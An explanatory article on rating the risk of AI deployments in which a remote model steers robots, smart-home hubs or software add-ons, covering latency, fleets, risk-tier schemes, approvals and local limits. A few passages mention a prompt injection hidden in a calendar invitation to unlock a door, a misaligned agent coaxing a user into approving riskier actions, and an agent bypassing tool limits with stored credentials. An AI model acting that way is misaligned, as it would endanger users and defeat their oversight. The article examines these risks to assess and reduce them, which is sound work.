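# Rating the risk of AI deployments whose model runs far from the devices it controls

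## What is a remotely steered AI deployment, and how does it work?

In a remotely steered AI deployment, an AI model runs on computers in one place, and a device or program in another place, such as a robot arm, a door lock or office software, carries out the model's decisions. The device or program needs little computing power of its own because the model works out what to do. Engineers split systems this way mainly because models that can look at a cluttered table, follow a spoken request and move an arm accordingly are large, and the processors that run them quickly are expensive and use a lot of electricity. The split also makes it harder to judge how dangerous a deployment is, because inspecting the device doesn't reveal what the model can do.

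### The parts and their names

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and on its own it does nothing more. A developer determines its numerical settings, often billions of them, by training it on data. An AI system is the model together with everything that puts it to use, such as the software that supplies its input, the sensors, and the screen or motor that receives its output. Often one company supplies the model and another builds the system.

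In a remotely steered deployment, the *remote model* is the AI model that decides what to do. It runs on computers away from where its decisions take effect, whether on a workstation across the room or in a data centre on another continent. The *endpoint* is the local device or program that carries out the model's commands. Its *actuator* is the part that changes something, such as a motor, a lock or a permission to write to a database. The *control loop* is the cycle of sensing, sending the data to the model, deciding, returning a command and acting. The sensors then pick up the changed scene, and the cycle repeats.

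A *tier* is a risk class that determines which duties or safeguards apply to a deployment. Companies set tiers for their own products, and legislators set them for everyone. Whoever sets the tiers has to choose which features of a deployment count, and that choice is not obvious when the model runs far from the devices it controls.

Most published measurements of such systems come from robots that run vision-language-action (VLA) models. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) defines a VLA model as one that takes in camera images, the robot's own state (such as its joint positions) and an instruction in ordinary language, and returns a short sequence of future movements. The robot's controller executes this sequence, called an *action chunk*, before it calls the model again. Each chunk is sent in one message so that the device can keep moving while it waits for the next. Software agents work the same way,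 except that they send their commands to programs.

### One command, from camera to motor

Suppose a worker tells a robot arm to put a cup in a box, and the arm's model runs on a separate machine. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes how the command reaches the model. A program on the robot's side collects joint readings and pictures from an overhead camera and two wrist cameras, and keeps the newest set. At a fixed rate, another part of the program takes a snapshot of that set, adds the instruction and some timing information, and packs everything into one request. The request travels over a network to a server with a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that runs large models fast. If the robot's program and the model share one machine, the request can pass through shared memory instead, with no other change to the design.

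The part that runs locally can be very small. *OpenPi*, from the documentation for NVIDIA's robot-simulation toolkit Isaac Lab Arena, describes a "thin" client that sends observations to a model server and receives actions. The server's software package takes up about 19 gigabytes.

On the server, the model works in stages. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes them for π0, a widely used VLA model with about 2.7 billion parameters, on a two-armed robot with three cameras. A vision network turns each picture into 256 units of data called tokens. A language model processes the 768 picture tokens together with about 32 tokens of instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and refines it in ten passes into 50 future actions. Each action is a list of 14 numbers, one for each way the two arms can move.

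When the chunk reaches the robot, some time has passed since the snapshot, so the robot's program estimates the delay, finds the action in the chunk that matches the present moment, blends the new movements into the old ones and stores the result in a buffer. A separate local process takes actions from the buffer one by one and sends them to the motors at a constant rate. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* keeps these processes separate so that a slow response from the server cannot slow the local one. An action is typically a target, such as an elbow angle. The local motor controller turns the target into electric current, measures the joint's position, and corrects the current many times before the next target arrives.

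A builder can add a *local limit* between the buffer and the motor, such as a speed cap or an emergency stop. The endpoint enforces this limit, and the remote model cannot change it. If a chunk calls for the hand to move at 2 metres per second and the cap is 0.25 metres per second, the hand either moves at 0.25 or stops, depending on how the builder designed the cap. The cap applies whatever the reason for the command. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that tests count separately the actions that a robot carries out on time, those it discards and those that a safety function alters. This seems right, because without separate counts a model that often issues dangerous commands behind a strict local limit would look much like a model that rarely issues them.

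Some local safeguards are looser than this. *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, adds a monitor that compares what the gripper should be doing with the load and position of its motor. When the fingers close on nothing, the monitor discards the queued actions, makes a short recovery movement and requests a new chunk from the server. In trials where scripted human interference forced empty grasps, success rose from 32% to 100% with one model and from 40% to 82% with another. The monitor uses no extra sensor or learned model. But the remote model still chooses what to do after the recovery movement, so the monitor helps the robot recover from mistakes without restricting what the model may do.

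### How long the endpoint can wait

A command that takes a detour through a data centre arrives late. How late may it be? Let each chunk hold *k* actions, and let the endpoint execute *f* actions per second. One chunk then lasts *k/f* seconds. If the endpoint requests the next chunk at the moment it starts on the present one, the motion continues only if

round trip < *k/f*

where the round trip comprises the upload, the inference (the model's computation) and the return. With 15 actions per chunk at 30 per second, the limit is 0.5 seconds. With single actions at 10 per second, it is 0.1 seconds. A round trip of 0.2 seconds would suit the first robot and leave the second standing still half the time.

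Longer chunks give a device more time before it needs the next decision, and they add little delay. Jiang and colleagues estimate that lengthening a chunk from 50 actions to 250 increases the delay of a π0 decision by only 11%.

Ordinary designs allow a shorter round trip than the limit *k/f*, because the endpoint usually sends its request after the first action. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes software that links a robot to a possibly distant server and sends the request when the share of actions left in the queue drops below a threshold *g*. The answer has to arrive before the remaining actions run out, so the longest permissible round trip is *g* × *k/f*. *Async Inference*, a user guide from the robot maker Trossen Robotics, gives an example with 50 actions per chunk and a threshold of 0.5. At 30 actions per second, that allows about 0.83 seconds out of a possible 1.67. *React When You Need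 To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves less time. Its robot's controller runs on a small computer and the model on a separate workstation, and by default the request goes out when only five of the 50 actions remain, which is about 0.17 seconds' worth. *SmolVLA* works out its condition for the average delay and treats the network's share as negligible. Both simplifications fit a server in the same building better than one overseas, where a single slow answer can empty the queue even if the average delay is well within the limit.

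The limit on the round trip drops further because a chunk's first actions are out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the endpoint skips those actions and waits for each answer before it sends the next request. Each chunk then loses one round trip's worth of actions, and the remaining actions must last for another round trip while the next chunk is on its way. The round trip can therefore take at most half of *k/f*, or 0.25 seconds in the example with 15 actions. This follows from the schedules that *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out for robots that keep moving during inference.

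The simplest endpoints finish a chunk of actions, then request the next one and stay still until it arrives. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports measurements from an industrial arm that worked this way, executing chunks of 25 actions at 20 per second. As the round trip rose from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds across four computing set-ups, the arm's average pace fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second. The pace should be roughly *k* divided by the sum of the round trip and *k/f*, where *k* is the number of actions in a chunk and *f* is the number executed per second while the arm is moving. That gives 18.4 and 5.1, close to the measured values.

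If the cup stays where it is, a pause mostly just adds time. Delay does more harm when the object is moving. Wen and colleagues simulated robots that had to grasp, fill or open moving objects, and varied only the delay. With the target moving at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another, even though the target moves only a centimetre in that time. Part of the drop comes from pauses, which disrupt tasks that need continuous motion, such as pulling open a drawer. The rest comes from acting on old pictures. If the robot executes five actions per chunk at 50 milliseconds each, and the delay is 100 milliseconds, the average action is based on a picture 200 milliseconds old.

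Meeting the timing condition therefore only ensures that the robot does not run out of actions. Wu and colleagues note that its movement can still jerk between chunks because the model generates each one independently. Longer chunks make the condition easier to meet, but the robot then acts for longer on an image that may be out of date. *Physical AI* points out this trade-off and calls for software that can cancel queued actions and let old ones expire. Wu and colleagues' method checks up to 15 times a second whether the scene still resembles the image used to generate the current chunk, and requests a new chunk early if it does not. They tested it on a real arm with a stationary obstacle, and with a person's hand blocking the arm's path or moving its target away. The method succeeded in 95% of trials on average, 55 percentage points above the best competing method. The check ran on the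 same workstation as the model, so the endpoint could not have performed it alone.

One remote model can also steer many endpoints, which together form its *fleet*. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (Bansal, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ten real arms run from a single GPU. The arms sorted toy bricks, and each chunk held 20 actions, executed at 30 per second. Some arms picked moving bricks off a turntable, and these normally executed at most ten actions from a chunk, which took about a third of a second. The set-up remained practical with network delays of up to 50 milliseconds, a typical round trip between the coasts of the United States.

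Sharing a GPU among the arms was difficult. A GPU is most efficient when it handles several requests in one batch, but a larger batch delays every answer in it, and an arm that runs out of actions stands idle, which Bansal and colleagues call starvation. Their server keeps an up-to-date copy of every arm's queue and predicts which arms to serve next to keep the fleet moving. This raised total output by up to 18%. How quickly one arm reacts therefore depends on what the other nine need at that moment, and examining a single arm would not reveal this dependence.

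### On the device, nearby or in the cloud

Jiang and colleagues built a calculator, VLA-Perf, that estimates how distance affects delay by adding the computing time and the transfer time for a given model, chip and network. The table gives some of their 2026 estimates for π0 when the robot waits for each answer before sending the next request. The onboard chip is NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, made for robots, and the server chip is a B100, made for data centres.

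| Where the model runs | Connection | Delay per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | none | 52.6 ms | 19.0 |
| Nearby server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 119.7 |
| Nearby server | 5G | 27.8 ms | 35.9 |
| Nearby server | 4G | 73.0 ms | 13.7 |
| Cloud | wired, fast link | 23.4 ms | 42.8 |
| Cloud | 4G, then a slow link | 273.4 ms | 3.7 |

On these figures, a robot with a good connection gets its answer from a distant data centre in less than half the time it would need to compute the answer on board. Computing on board is faster only when the connection is poor. The figures are upper bounds on speed, since the calculator assumes that every chip performs at its theoretical best. Jiang and colleagues found that a carefully tuned implementation on a consumer GPU reached between 73% and 83% of the predicted speed. They regard 10 decisions per second as acceptable and 100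 as high performance. Wen and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later noted that the earlier work had not tested how those rates affect success at a task.

Sending requests without waiting for each answer affects the decision rate (last column) far more than the delay (the column before it). Over the worst connection, the rate rises from 3.7 to 50.5 decisions per second, but each decision still arrives 273 milliseconds after the picture it is based on.

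The ability to run larger models is a stronger reason to use a data centre than speed is. The B100 could run a hypothetical version of π0 with 81 billion parameters, thirty times the original, at 9.6 decisions per second. The onboard chip could not run that version at all, and reached only 2.1 decisions per second with a 17-billion-parameter version. Larger VLA models tend to do better at their tasks, so an operator can switch to a much more capable model without changing the robot.

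### Splitting the work

Some robots carry a GPU, so the model can be divided between robot and server. Jiang and colleagues estimated the speed of a split that puts the vision and language parts on the server and the action expert on the robot. In their estimates, it was always slower than running everything on the server, and in most cases slower than running everything on the robot. The delay arises because the robot first has to download the language model's intermediate results, which takes an estimated 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. *EcoVLA* (2026) adds that neither full offloading to a server nor a fixed split reliably meets real-time needs when network quality and server load vary.

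*RAPID* (Zheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the robot uses its joint sensors to decide when to request new actions from the cloud. It reads the sensors about 500 times a second and executes actions about 20 times a second. It calculates how abruptly the joints are accelerating and how abruptly the forces on them are changing, then scores each by how far it departs from its recent average. The weight on the acceleration score is the current joint speed divided by the maximum, and the weight on the force score is one minus that ratio, so acceleration counts for more when the robot moves fast and force counts for more when it moves slowly. The robot carries on with its stored chunk of actions until either weighted score crosses its threshold. It then drops the rest of the chunk, sends a new picture to the cloud and receives a new chunk. A short cooldown then keeps it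 from flooding the network with requests.

The triggers are used because most movements are routine. In three test tasks, more than 80% of actions received little of the model's attention. The remaining, important actions tended to coincide with jumps in force, such as when a gripper touches an object.

Zheng and colleagues report that RAPID took 239.7 milliseconds in total on real arms, 1.73 times as fast as a method that splits the work by how uncertain the model is about what it sees, which took 414.1. Running the whole model on the robot took 812.6 milliseconds, and running it all in the cloud took 121.5, about half of RAPID's time. Because the cloud alone was faster, the argument for splitting has to rest on reducing the load on the network and the server. RAPID uses the cloud during contact, grasping and sudden changes of direction, so a risk assessor who counts only minutes might conclude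 that the robot runs mostly on its own, even though the remote model takes over whenever something delicate happens.

### Why reflexes stay local and plans can travel

A check that runs 500 times a second has two milliseconds for each cycle. Jiang and colleagues use network figures in which a message takes 2.5 milliseconds to cross Wi-Fi 7 in one direction, 10 to cross 5G and 100 to cross a slow link to the cloud, before any computation. A wireless robot therefore cannot rely on a remote server for its fastest corrections, however powerful the server is. A check that runs on the robot also keeps working when the connection drops. A plan such as "fetch the blue crate, then the red one" stays sound for many seconds, so a delay of a fifth of a second does it no harm.

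Many designers therefore pair a slow planner with a fast action model. In the arrangement that Jiang and colleagues examine, the planner runs 5 to 10 times a second, and the action model runs more often, using the newest images. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a current example of such a planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents advances in video understanding, tool use and coordinating several robots. Developers access the model through Google's Gemini API (iClarified, *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics ER 2 With Multi-Robot Collaboration*, 2026), so they use it as a remote service.

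There is also a strong movement toward models that fit on the robot. Its best-known recent result is Jetson-PI, since renamed EagleVLA. A Jetson Orin, a low-power computer that a robot can carry, needs about 1.4 seconds for one pass of π0.5, a later relative of π0, which allows 0.70 decisions per second. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate to 10.30, partly by adding a small network that predicts how the scene will look once the robot has carried out its queued actions and estimates how reliable that prediction is. While confidence is high, the robot skips the compute-heavy vision and language parts and reruns only the action expert. The rest of the speedup came from better software. A complete pass, with new camera images, still takes 271 milliseconds, so many of the ten decisions per second are based on a predicted scene.

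The robot still did well when Yang and colleagues had it pick up, fold and put away clothes, with ten attempts at each step. It folded successfully eight times, compared with seven using a desktop GPU and none using the Orin without the new method. They also calculate that a robot carrying the desktop GPU would run for only a sixth as long on its battery, a problem that a remote server avoids. But they object that servers add network delay and confine the robot to places with coverage. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* also supports onboard computing, finding that modest chips of the right size can meet a robot's control rate with less money and energy than flagship GPUs. Yang and colleagues concede, though, that their method may not close the gap as models grow. Each generation of models will probably move onto the robot as chips improve, while the largest and newest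 remain in the data centre.

### Three constructed cases

Three invented deployments, none of them a real product, show how much the arrangement can vary.

The first is a warehouse robot, a wheeled, one-armed machine that moves boxes in a hall where people also work. The robot itself has cameras, a small controller that stores action chunks and drives the motors, a speed cap, and a bumper that cuts the power on contact. A VLA model in a data centre processes the camera images, chooses the box and the route, and sends 15 actions at a time, which the robot executes at 30 per second, so the round trip must stay under half a second. The same model steers forty of these robots. Each one can move or damage goods and can injure people.

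The home hub is a small box that relays commands to the front door lock and an electric heater. The house also has a radio link, a program that checks whether commands come from the right account, and a cut-out that switches the heater off if it overheats. A general-purpose language model in the cloud interprets what the residents say, consults their calendar, and decides when to unlock the door and when to heat. It sends one command at a time, and a delay of a second or two doesn't matter. The hub can let a stranger in, shut a resident out, or leave a frail person's bedroom cold all night. The cut-out protects against fire, but nothing in the house checks whether the door should be unlocked.

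The recruiter's browser add-on copies the applications for a vacancy from the recruiter's computer and sends them to a distant AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. The agent reads the applications, compares them with the job description and ranks the applicants. The add-on then files the ranking in the employer's database under the recruiter's own login. It has no moving parts, and its actuator is the permission to write to the database, which lets the agent change the order in which applicants appear, and so who gets an interview. The add-on can only fill in the ranking field, so it cannot delete an application or send a rejection. It needs less computing power than the web page it sits on.

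## Why can a score based on the device misjudge the risk?

A ranking by computing power would put the recruiter's browser add-on last and the home hub just above it. An assessor who followed that ranking would give both the lightest duties, although the add-on influences who gets a job interview and the hub opens a front door. An *endpoint score* is a rating calculated only from features of the endpoint, such as its computing power or how often a person must approve its actions. How much such scores matter depends on whether anyone uses them, so this section first looks at what published schemes measure.

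### What published schemes measure

Nearly all of them include autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels, each named after the user's role, and illustrates them with an agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

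- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** user and agent share out the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control.
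- **Level 4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step signed off.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user can read the activity log and switch the agent off, and nothing else.

The model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels because the example illustrates Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can ask before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

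A level on this scale therefore reveals little about what the remote model can do. However, Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with a test in which a person stands by while the agent attempts a set of tasks. The level depends on the least help the agent needs to reach a required success rate. A better model needs less help, so a new remote model could raise the level without any change to the design. An assessor who read the level off the design would notice no change in the level.

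Other schemes combine autonomy with the damage an agent could do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) multiplies four factors: how critical the service is, how autonomous the AI is, what permissions it holds and how far the harm could spread. Its example scores run from 1 for a low-risk writing aid to 48 for an agent that can change access policies in a live system. *Recursive Governance* (2026) multiplies impact by autonomy, then adds the result, weighted at 0.6, to a capped score for tools, weighted at 0.4. *MI9* (2025) gives equal weight to autonomy, the ability to adapt to feedback and the ability to retain information between sessions.

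The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital media and technology, lists risk factors but gives no formula. The factors include access to sensitive data, whether the agent can write as well as read, whether its actions are reversible, and how much autonomy it has. One factor concerns the remote side. An agent that an outside party supplies or operates counts as riskier because the organisation using it may have limited visibility and control. None of these schemes has a factor for how capable the model is.

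No prominent scheme sorts deployments into tiers by the computing power of the device. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) comes closest, with a research proposal for software that continually estimates an AI system's risk from its behaviour. The software needs a starting estimate before it has observed anything, and part of that estimate comes from hardware features such as processing speed, memory and the budget for inference. But this means the hardware allocated to the whole AI system, which would include a GPU in a data centre, and the data and the model have separate starting estimates. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes device classes based on local computing power, but uses them to guide hardware purchases and to decide which queries may leave an organisation.

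So the complaint that people rate AI deployments by local computing power applies to almost nobody. Local computing power did once make some sense as a rule of thumb, though. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that when a model runs entirely on a robot, the onboard hardware limits its performance. The survey compares OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 7 billion parameters, with a lightweight onboard model that has 7.4 million. If a robot that could run only the small model is connected to a data centre, it can act on the decisions of a model about 950 times as large.

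### Scoring the warehouse robot

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a scoring rule detailed enough to try out. An assessor scores an agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions and picks one of the five autonomy levels. Any score of 3, or autonomy level 5, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. Otherwise, any score of 2 puts it in Tier 2. An agent with only 1s goes in Tier 1, although autonomy level 3 or 4 can move a borderline case up. The rule is meant to keep many small dangers from hiding a serious one. It also assigns Tier 2 to any agent with an average score of 1.5 or more, but this never changes the result because an average that high requires at least one score of 2 or more.

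Suppose an outside company runs the warehouse robot's data centre, and the robot calls a supervisor in the hall only when it is stuck, which is autonomy level 4. An assessor might reasonably fill in the form as follows, first for one robot alone and then for the robot together with its remote model and fleet.

| Dimension | Robot alone | With model and fleet | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | A supervisor can step in |
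| Decision scope | 1 | 2 | One job, or the hall's whole flow of goods |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | 2 | A misplaced box upsets later jobs |
| Action authority | 3 | 3 | The arm moves without further approval |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | Another company's servers take part |
| Blast radius | 1 | 2 | People nearby, or everyone in the hall |
| Persistence | 1 | 1 | No lasting memory |
| Reversibility | 3 | 3 | Nobody can undo an injury |
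| Control authority | 1 | 3 | The model directs forty robots |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | Cameras film the staff |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 2 | The server pools images from forty robots |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 3 | Images leave the company |
| **Total (average)** | **19 (1.58)** | **28 (2.33)** | |
| **Tier** | **3** | **3** | |

Liu and colleagues reach the same tier in their sample profile of physical agents, which totals 23 and averages 1.92. They designed ARC for whole agents, so the right-hand column shows its intended use. The choice of column doesn't change this robot's tier, because an arm that can injure people scores 3 in both.

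If the remote model were replaced with one that misjudges distances twice as often, every entry in the table would stay the same. That does little harm here, since the third tier is the highest, but it could matter a great deal for a deployment near a boundary between tiers.

An assessor who looked only at the home hub's box, for example, could rate it Tier 2 because it has no memory, serves a single household, and controls a lock that anyone can turn back. Counting the language model, which runs on another company's servers, raises system reach to 3 and the hub to Tier 3. The recruiter's add-on is probably Tier 3 too, because applications contain sensitive personal data. If the employer removed that data before sending the applications, the tier might drop, but the agent would have just as much influence over who gets an interview.

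### Same device, same score, different risk

Let *x* stand for the features of the endpoint, such as the force of its motors, its permissions and its approval settings. Let *m* stand for the features of the remote side: which model it is, what tools it has, how many devices share it and who can update it. The risk *R*(*x*, *m*) is the expected harm over a year, found by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Banerjee and Raju also define AI risk this way. An endpoint score *s*(*x*) depends on *x* alone.

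Take two deployments with the same endpoint and different remote models, and let the correct boundary *b* between a lower and a higher tier lie between their risks:

*R*(*x*, *m*₁) < *b* ≤ *R*(*x*, *m*₂)

Both deployments have the score *s*(*x*), so both are placed in the same tier. As a result, the second has too few safeguards or the first has too many. Measuring the endpoint more carefully cannot fix this, because the two endpoints are identical.

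This is mathematically almost trivial, and it doesn't show how often the condition holds. Suppose a robot arm would cause 2 injuries per thousand robot-years with one model and 12 with another. An endpoint score puts the arm in the same tier with either model, so it is wrong for one of them if the boundary between tiers is 5, but for neither if the boundary is 20. An endpoint score works well enough when all the models that might plausibly steer a device leave its risk on the same side of the boundary.

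A cautious assessor could also rate each endpoint by its worst case, the largest *R*(*x*, *m*) over all the models that might control it. This score never understates a deployment's risk, but it subjects every well-run deployment to requirements meant for the worst ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the risk differs between the best and worst cases.

A score that depends on *m* alone can also misjudge the risk, because it puts a model in the same tier whether it steers a forklift or drafts invitations. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) examine this error in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They object to rules that assess a model mainly before release, since tools, extra computing time and restricted assets can add capability afterwards. They expect robot bodies to add capability too, an effect they call embodiment gain. For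 example, a chatbot's susceptibility to a manipulative prompt becomes a physical safety problem once the model controls a robot arm.

### Hidden and replaced models

An endpoint score goes wrong most directly when it misses a capability that can't be seen from the device. Suppose a language model replaces a simple program that had the home hub unlock the door at a fixed phrase, while the lock, the hub and the radio link stay the same. A stranger might now get in by sending a resident a calendar invitation with an instruction for the model hidden in the text.

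More capability doesn't always mean more risk. For example, a robot with a better vision model will probably hit fewer people with boxes. The formal argument requires only that the remote model raises or lowers the risk.

Even the name of the model may not be enough to determine what it can do. Goemans and colleagues describe a technique that uses more computing time on each answer. With it, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, performed on a par with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. An operator can make that kind of change in the data centre without replacing the model or the device.

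Replacing the model is nearly as easy. The score given at installation then no longer describes the deployment, even though the device has the same serial number and motors. Liu and colleagues concede that ARC gives a static snapshot, and they recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. But the device's owner has to learn of the change first. IMDA tells organisations to define which changes trigger a review. It describes how the accountancy firm PwC makes the team that builds its report-drafting agent, not the employees who use it, responsible for monitoring model changes, but a household with a smart lock has no such team.

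### One fault in ten thousand devices

Expected harm for a single device also doesn't account for many devices failing together. Suppose 10,000 home hubs each fail on 0.1% of days. If they fail independently, for example because their power supplies wear out, the average is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 failures a day. If the power supplies never fail, but a fault in the shared remote model makes all the hubs fail at once on 0.1% of days, the average is still 10 a day. An engineer testing a single hub from either fleet would measure the same failure rate, however many years the test ran.

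The daily number of failures varies far more in the second fleet than in the first. For *N* devices with a daily failure probability *p*, the standard deviation of the daily count, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) when failures are independent and *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) when they all coincide. That is about 3 failures in the first fleet and 316 in the second. The independent fleet has more than 20 failures on roughly one day in 600, and the chance that all 10,000 hubs fail on the same day is 1 in 10 to the power of 30,000. In the fleet with the shared fault, all 10,000 fail on the same day about once every three years.

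Most real fleets will fall somewhere in between. If the failures of any two devices have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). In this example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to 32, so even a weak common cause matters in a fleet this size.

A record with no failures is also weak evidence of safety. A company that ran the second fleet for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures, and could easily conclude that it had the safer product.

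Ten thousand hubs breaking on one day is worse than ten breaking on each of a thousand days, even though the average is the same, because locksmiths and emergency services can cope with ten calls a day but not ten thousand. The harm also depends on the kind of fault. A fault that stops the hubs leaves residents looking for their keys, while one that sends them the wrong commands could unlock 10,000 front doors in the same minute. However, a shared fault may be easier to fix, since engineers can restore the previous model everywhere at once, while each worn power supply needs a visit.

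Goemans and colleagues call it a monoculture when one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw turns up everywhere. Attackers can exploit the same concentration. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, treats the cloud as one of four layers through which faults and attacks can spread until they cause physical harm.

### Approvals that change little

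Schemes that rate autonomy give a lower rating when a person must approve the model's actions. This makes sense only if reviewers catch dangerous actions. If they catch a share *c* of them, a share 1 − *c* gets through, so lowering the rating by a whole tier assumes that *c* is large.

Anthropic has measured how well user approval stops dangerous commands in Claude Code, a program on a developer's computer that carries out the commands of a remote model. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, so most of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead despite the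 approval step. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than a developer with something to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default, auto mode, in which an automated check reviews most actions instead of the user. Still, a score that counts approvals would rate auto mode as more autonomous, and therefore riskier, because it involves the user less. In this experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, more than six times as many as the testers did.

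Feng and colleagues raise a related problem with ratings that depend on whether an agent can finish a task alone. A level 4 agent that can earn money once its user clicks a button poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself. They also ask how a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A more persuasive remote model would presumably be better at this, even if the approval settings stayed the same.

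A supervisor cannot approve each of the warehouse robot's commands, because the robot consumes two action chunks a second, or 7,200 an hour. The supervisor could approve only something larger, such as the plan for the next ten boxes. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, though a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, since few refusals and quick answers can both be signs of rubber-stamping. An assessor can collect those two numbers only after the system is running, so a score fixed before deployment cannot include them.

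### What a local limit can guarantee

The best defence of endpoint scores is that a device's physical limits can restrict the harm it does. A motor too weak to hurt anyone is safe to touch even if the model controlling it is faulty or an attacker has taken over. If a local limit is strict enough, even the worst-case *R*(*x*, *m*) stays below the lowest tier boundary. The endpoint score is then correct for every possible *m*, and the assessor can ignore the remote model.

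The revised international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, works this way, dividing robots into two classes (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). A robot belongs to Class I if its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms, its tool point cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second, and it cannot press with more than 50 newtons. All other robots are Class II. The force limit draws on experiments at the University of Mainz, where 50 newtons was below the pain threshold for every body part tested. At the weight and speed limits, the moving parts have about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, roughly that of a small apple that has fallen 30 centimetres.

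These figures describe what the robot could do without its safety functions, so a fast robot with its speed capped at 250 millimetres per second doesn't qualify for Class I. The warehouse robot belongs in Class II whatever its cap, and its weight would probably put it there anyway, because the standard counts a moving base as part of the mass. The standard allows Class I robots to have simpler safety circuits because they are physically harmless.

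Even under this standard, the robot's class alone doesn't determine the risk. The standard covers the robot without its tool, and Ferraro and colleagues stress that whoever builds the finished machine must assess the risk again, since a welding torch makes even a gentle arm dangerous. They conclude that some uses of a Class I robot will need stronger safety functions than the class requires.

The same reasoning applies to software. IMDA advises organisations to block forbidden actions in the tool itself, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. The recruiter's add-on works this way, since it can fill in only the ranking field. But such a block limits only the harm it addresses. The agent can still rank every applicant unfairly, because its job requires it to fill in that field.

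An agent with a user's credentials can bypass a limit entirely. If the recruiter stores the database login with the remote service so that the agent can work overnight, the agent can open the database directly with all the recruiter's rights, and the restriction in the add-on no longer matters. Giving the agent its own account, as IMDA suggests for one widely used agent platform, prevents this if the database itself restricts that account.

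Limits on single devices also cap only the harm each device can do alone, and there may be no local limit on the harm they can do together. Forty slow robots can block every exit of a hall without breaking a speed cap. If each of the 10,000 home hubs controls a 2-kilowatt heater, the remote model can switch 20 megawatts on or off at once while every heater stays within its safe temperature.

Some limits on a device can be changed remotely. Moving a steel stop on a robot's joint takes someone on site with a tool, but in many products the manufacturer can change a software speed cap over the network. The contents page of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists separate entries for mechanical and software-based limits on motion, for setting the parameters of safety functions and for cybersecurity. If the remote model, or anyone who takes over its server, can raise a cap, the cap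 gives no protection when people need it most. Before relying on a limit, an assessor has to find out who can change it and from where.

### Much computing power, little power to harm

An endpoint score based on computing power would also overstate some risks. The most powerful class of personal computer in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* has up to 128 gigabytes of memory and runs models with 70 billion parameters. Suppose a novelist uses one to draft chapters, with no network connection and no tools beyond a text editor. The computer would rank far above the home hub, although it could do little harm beyond wasting the novelist's time. It could do much more if it had a network connection and a few passwords.

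Other features can mislead in the same way. *Recursive Governance* gives the example of a read-only agent with 60 tools, more than any other agent in its inventory. Adding up the tools would have given it a score of 32, near the top tier. Because the formula caps the tool score and gives more weight to impact and autonomy, the agent scores 9.2 out of a possible 38, which is in the lowest tier.

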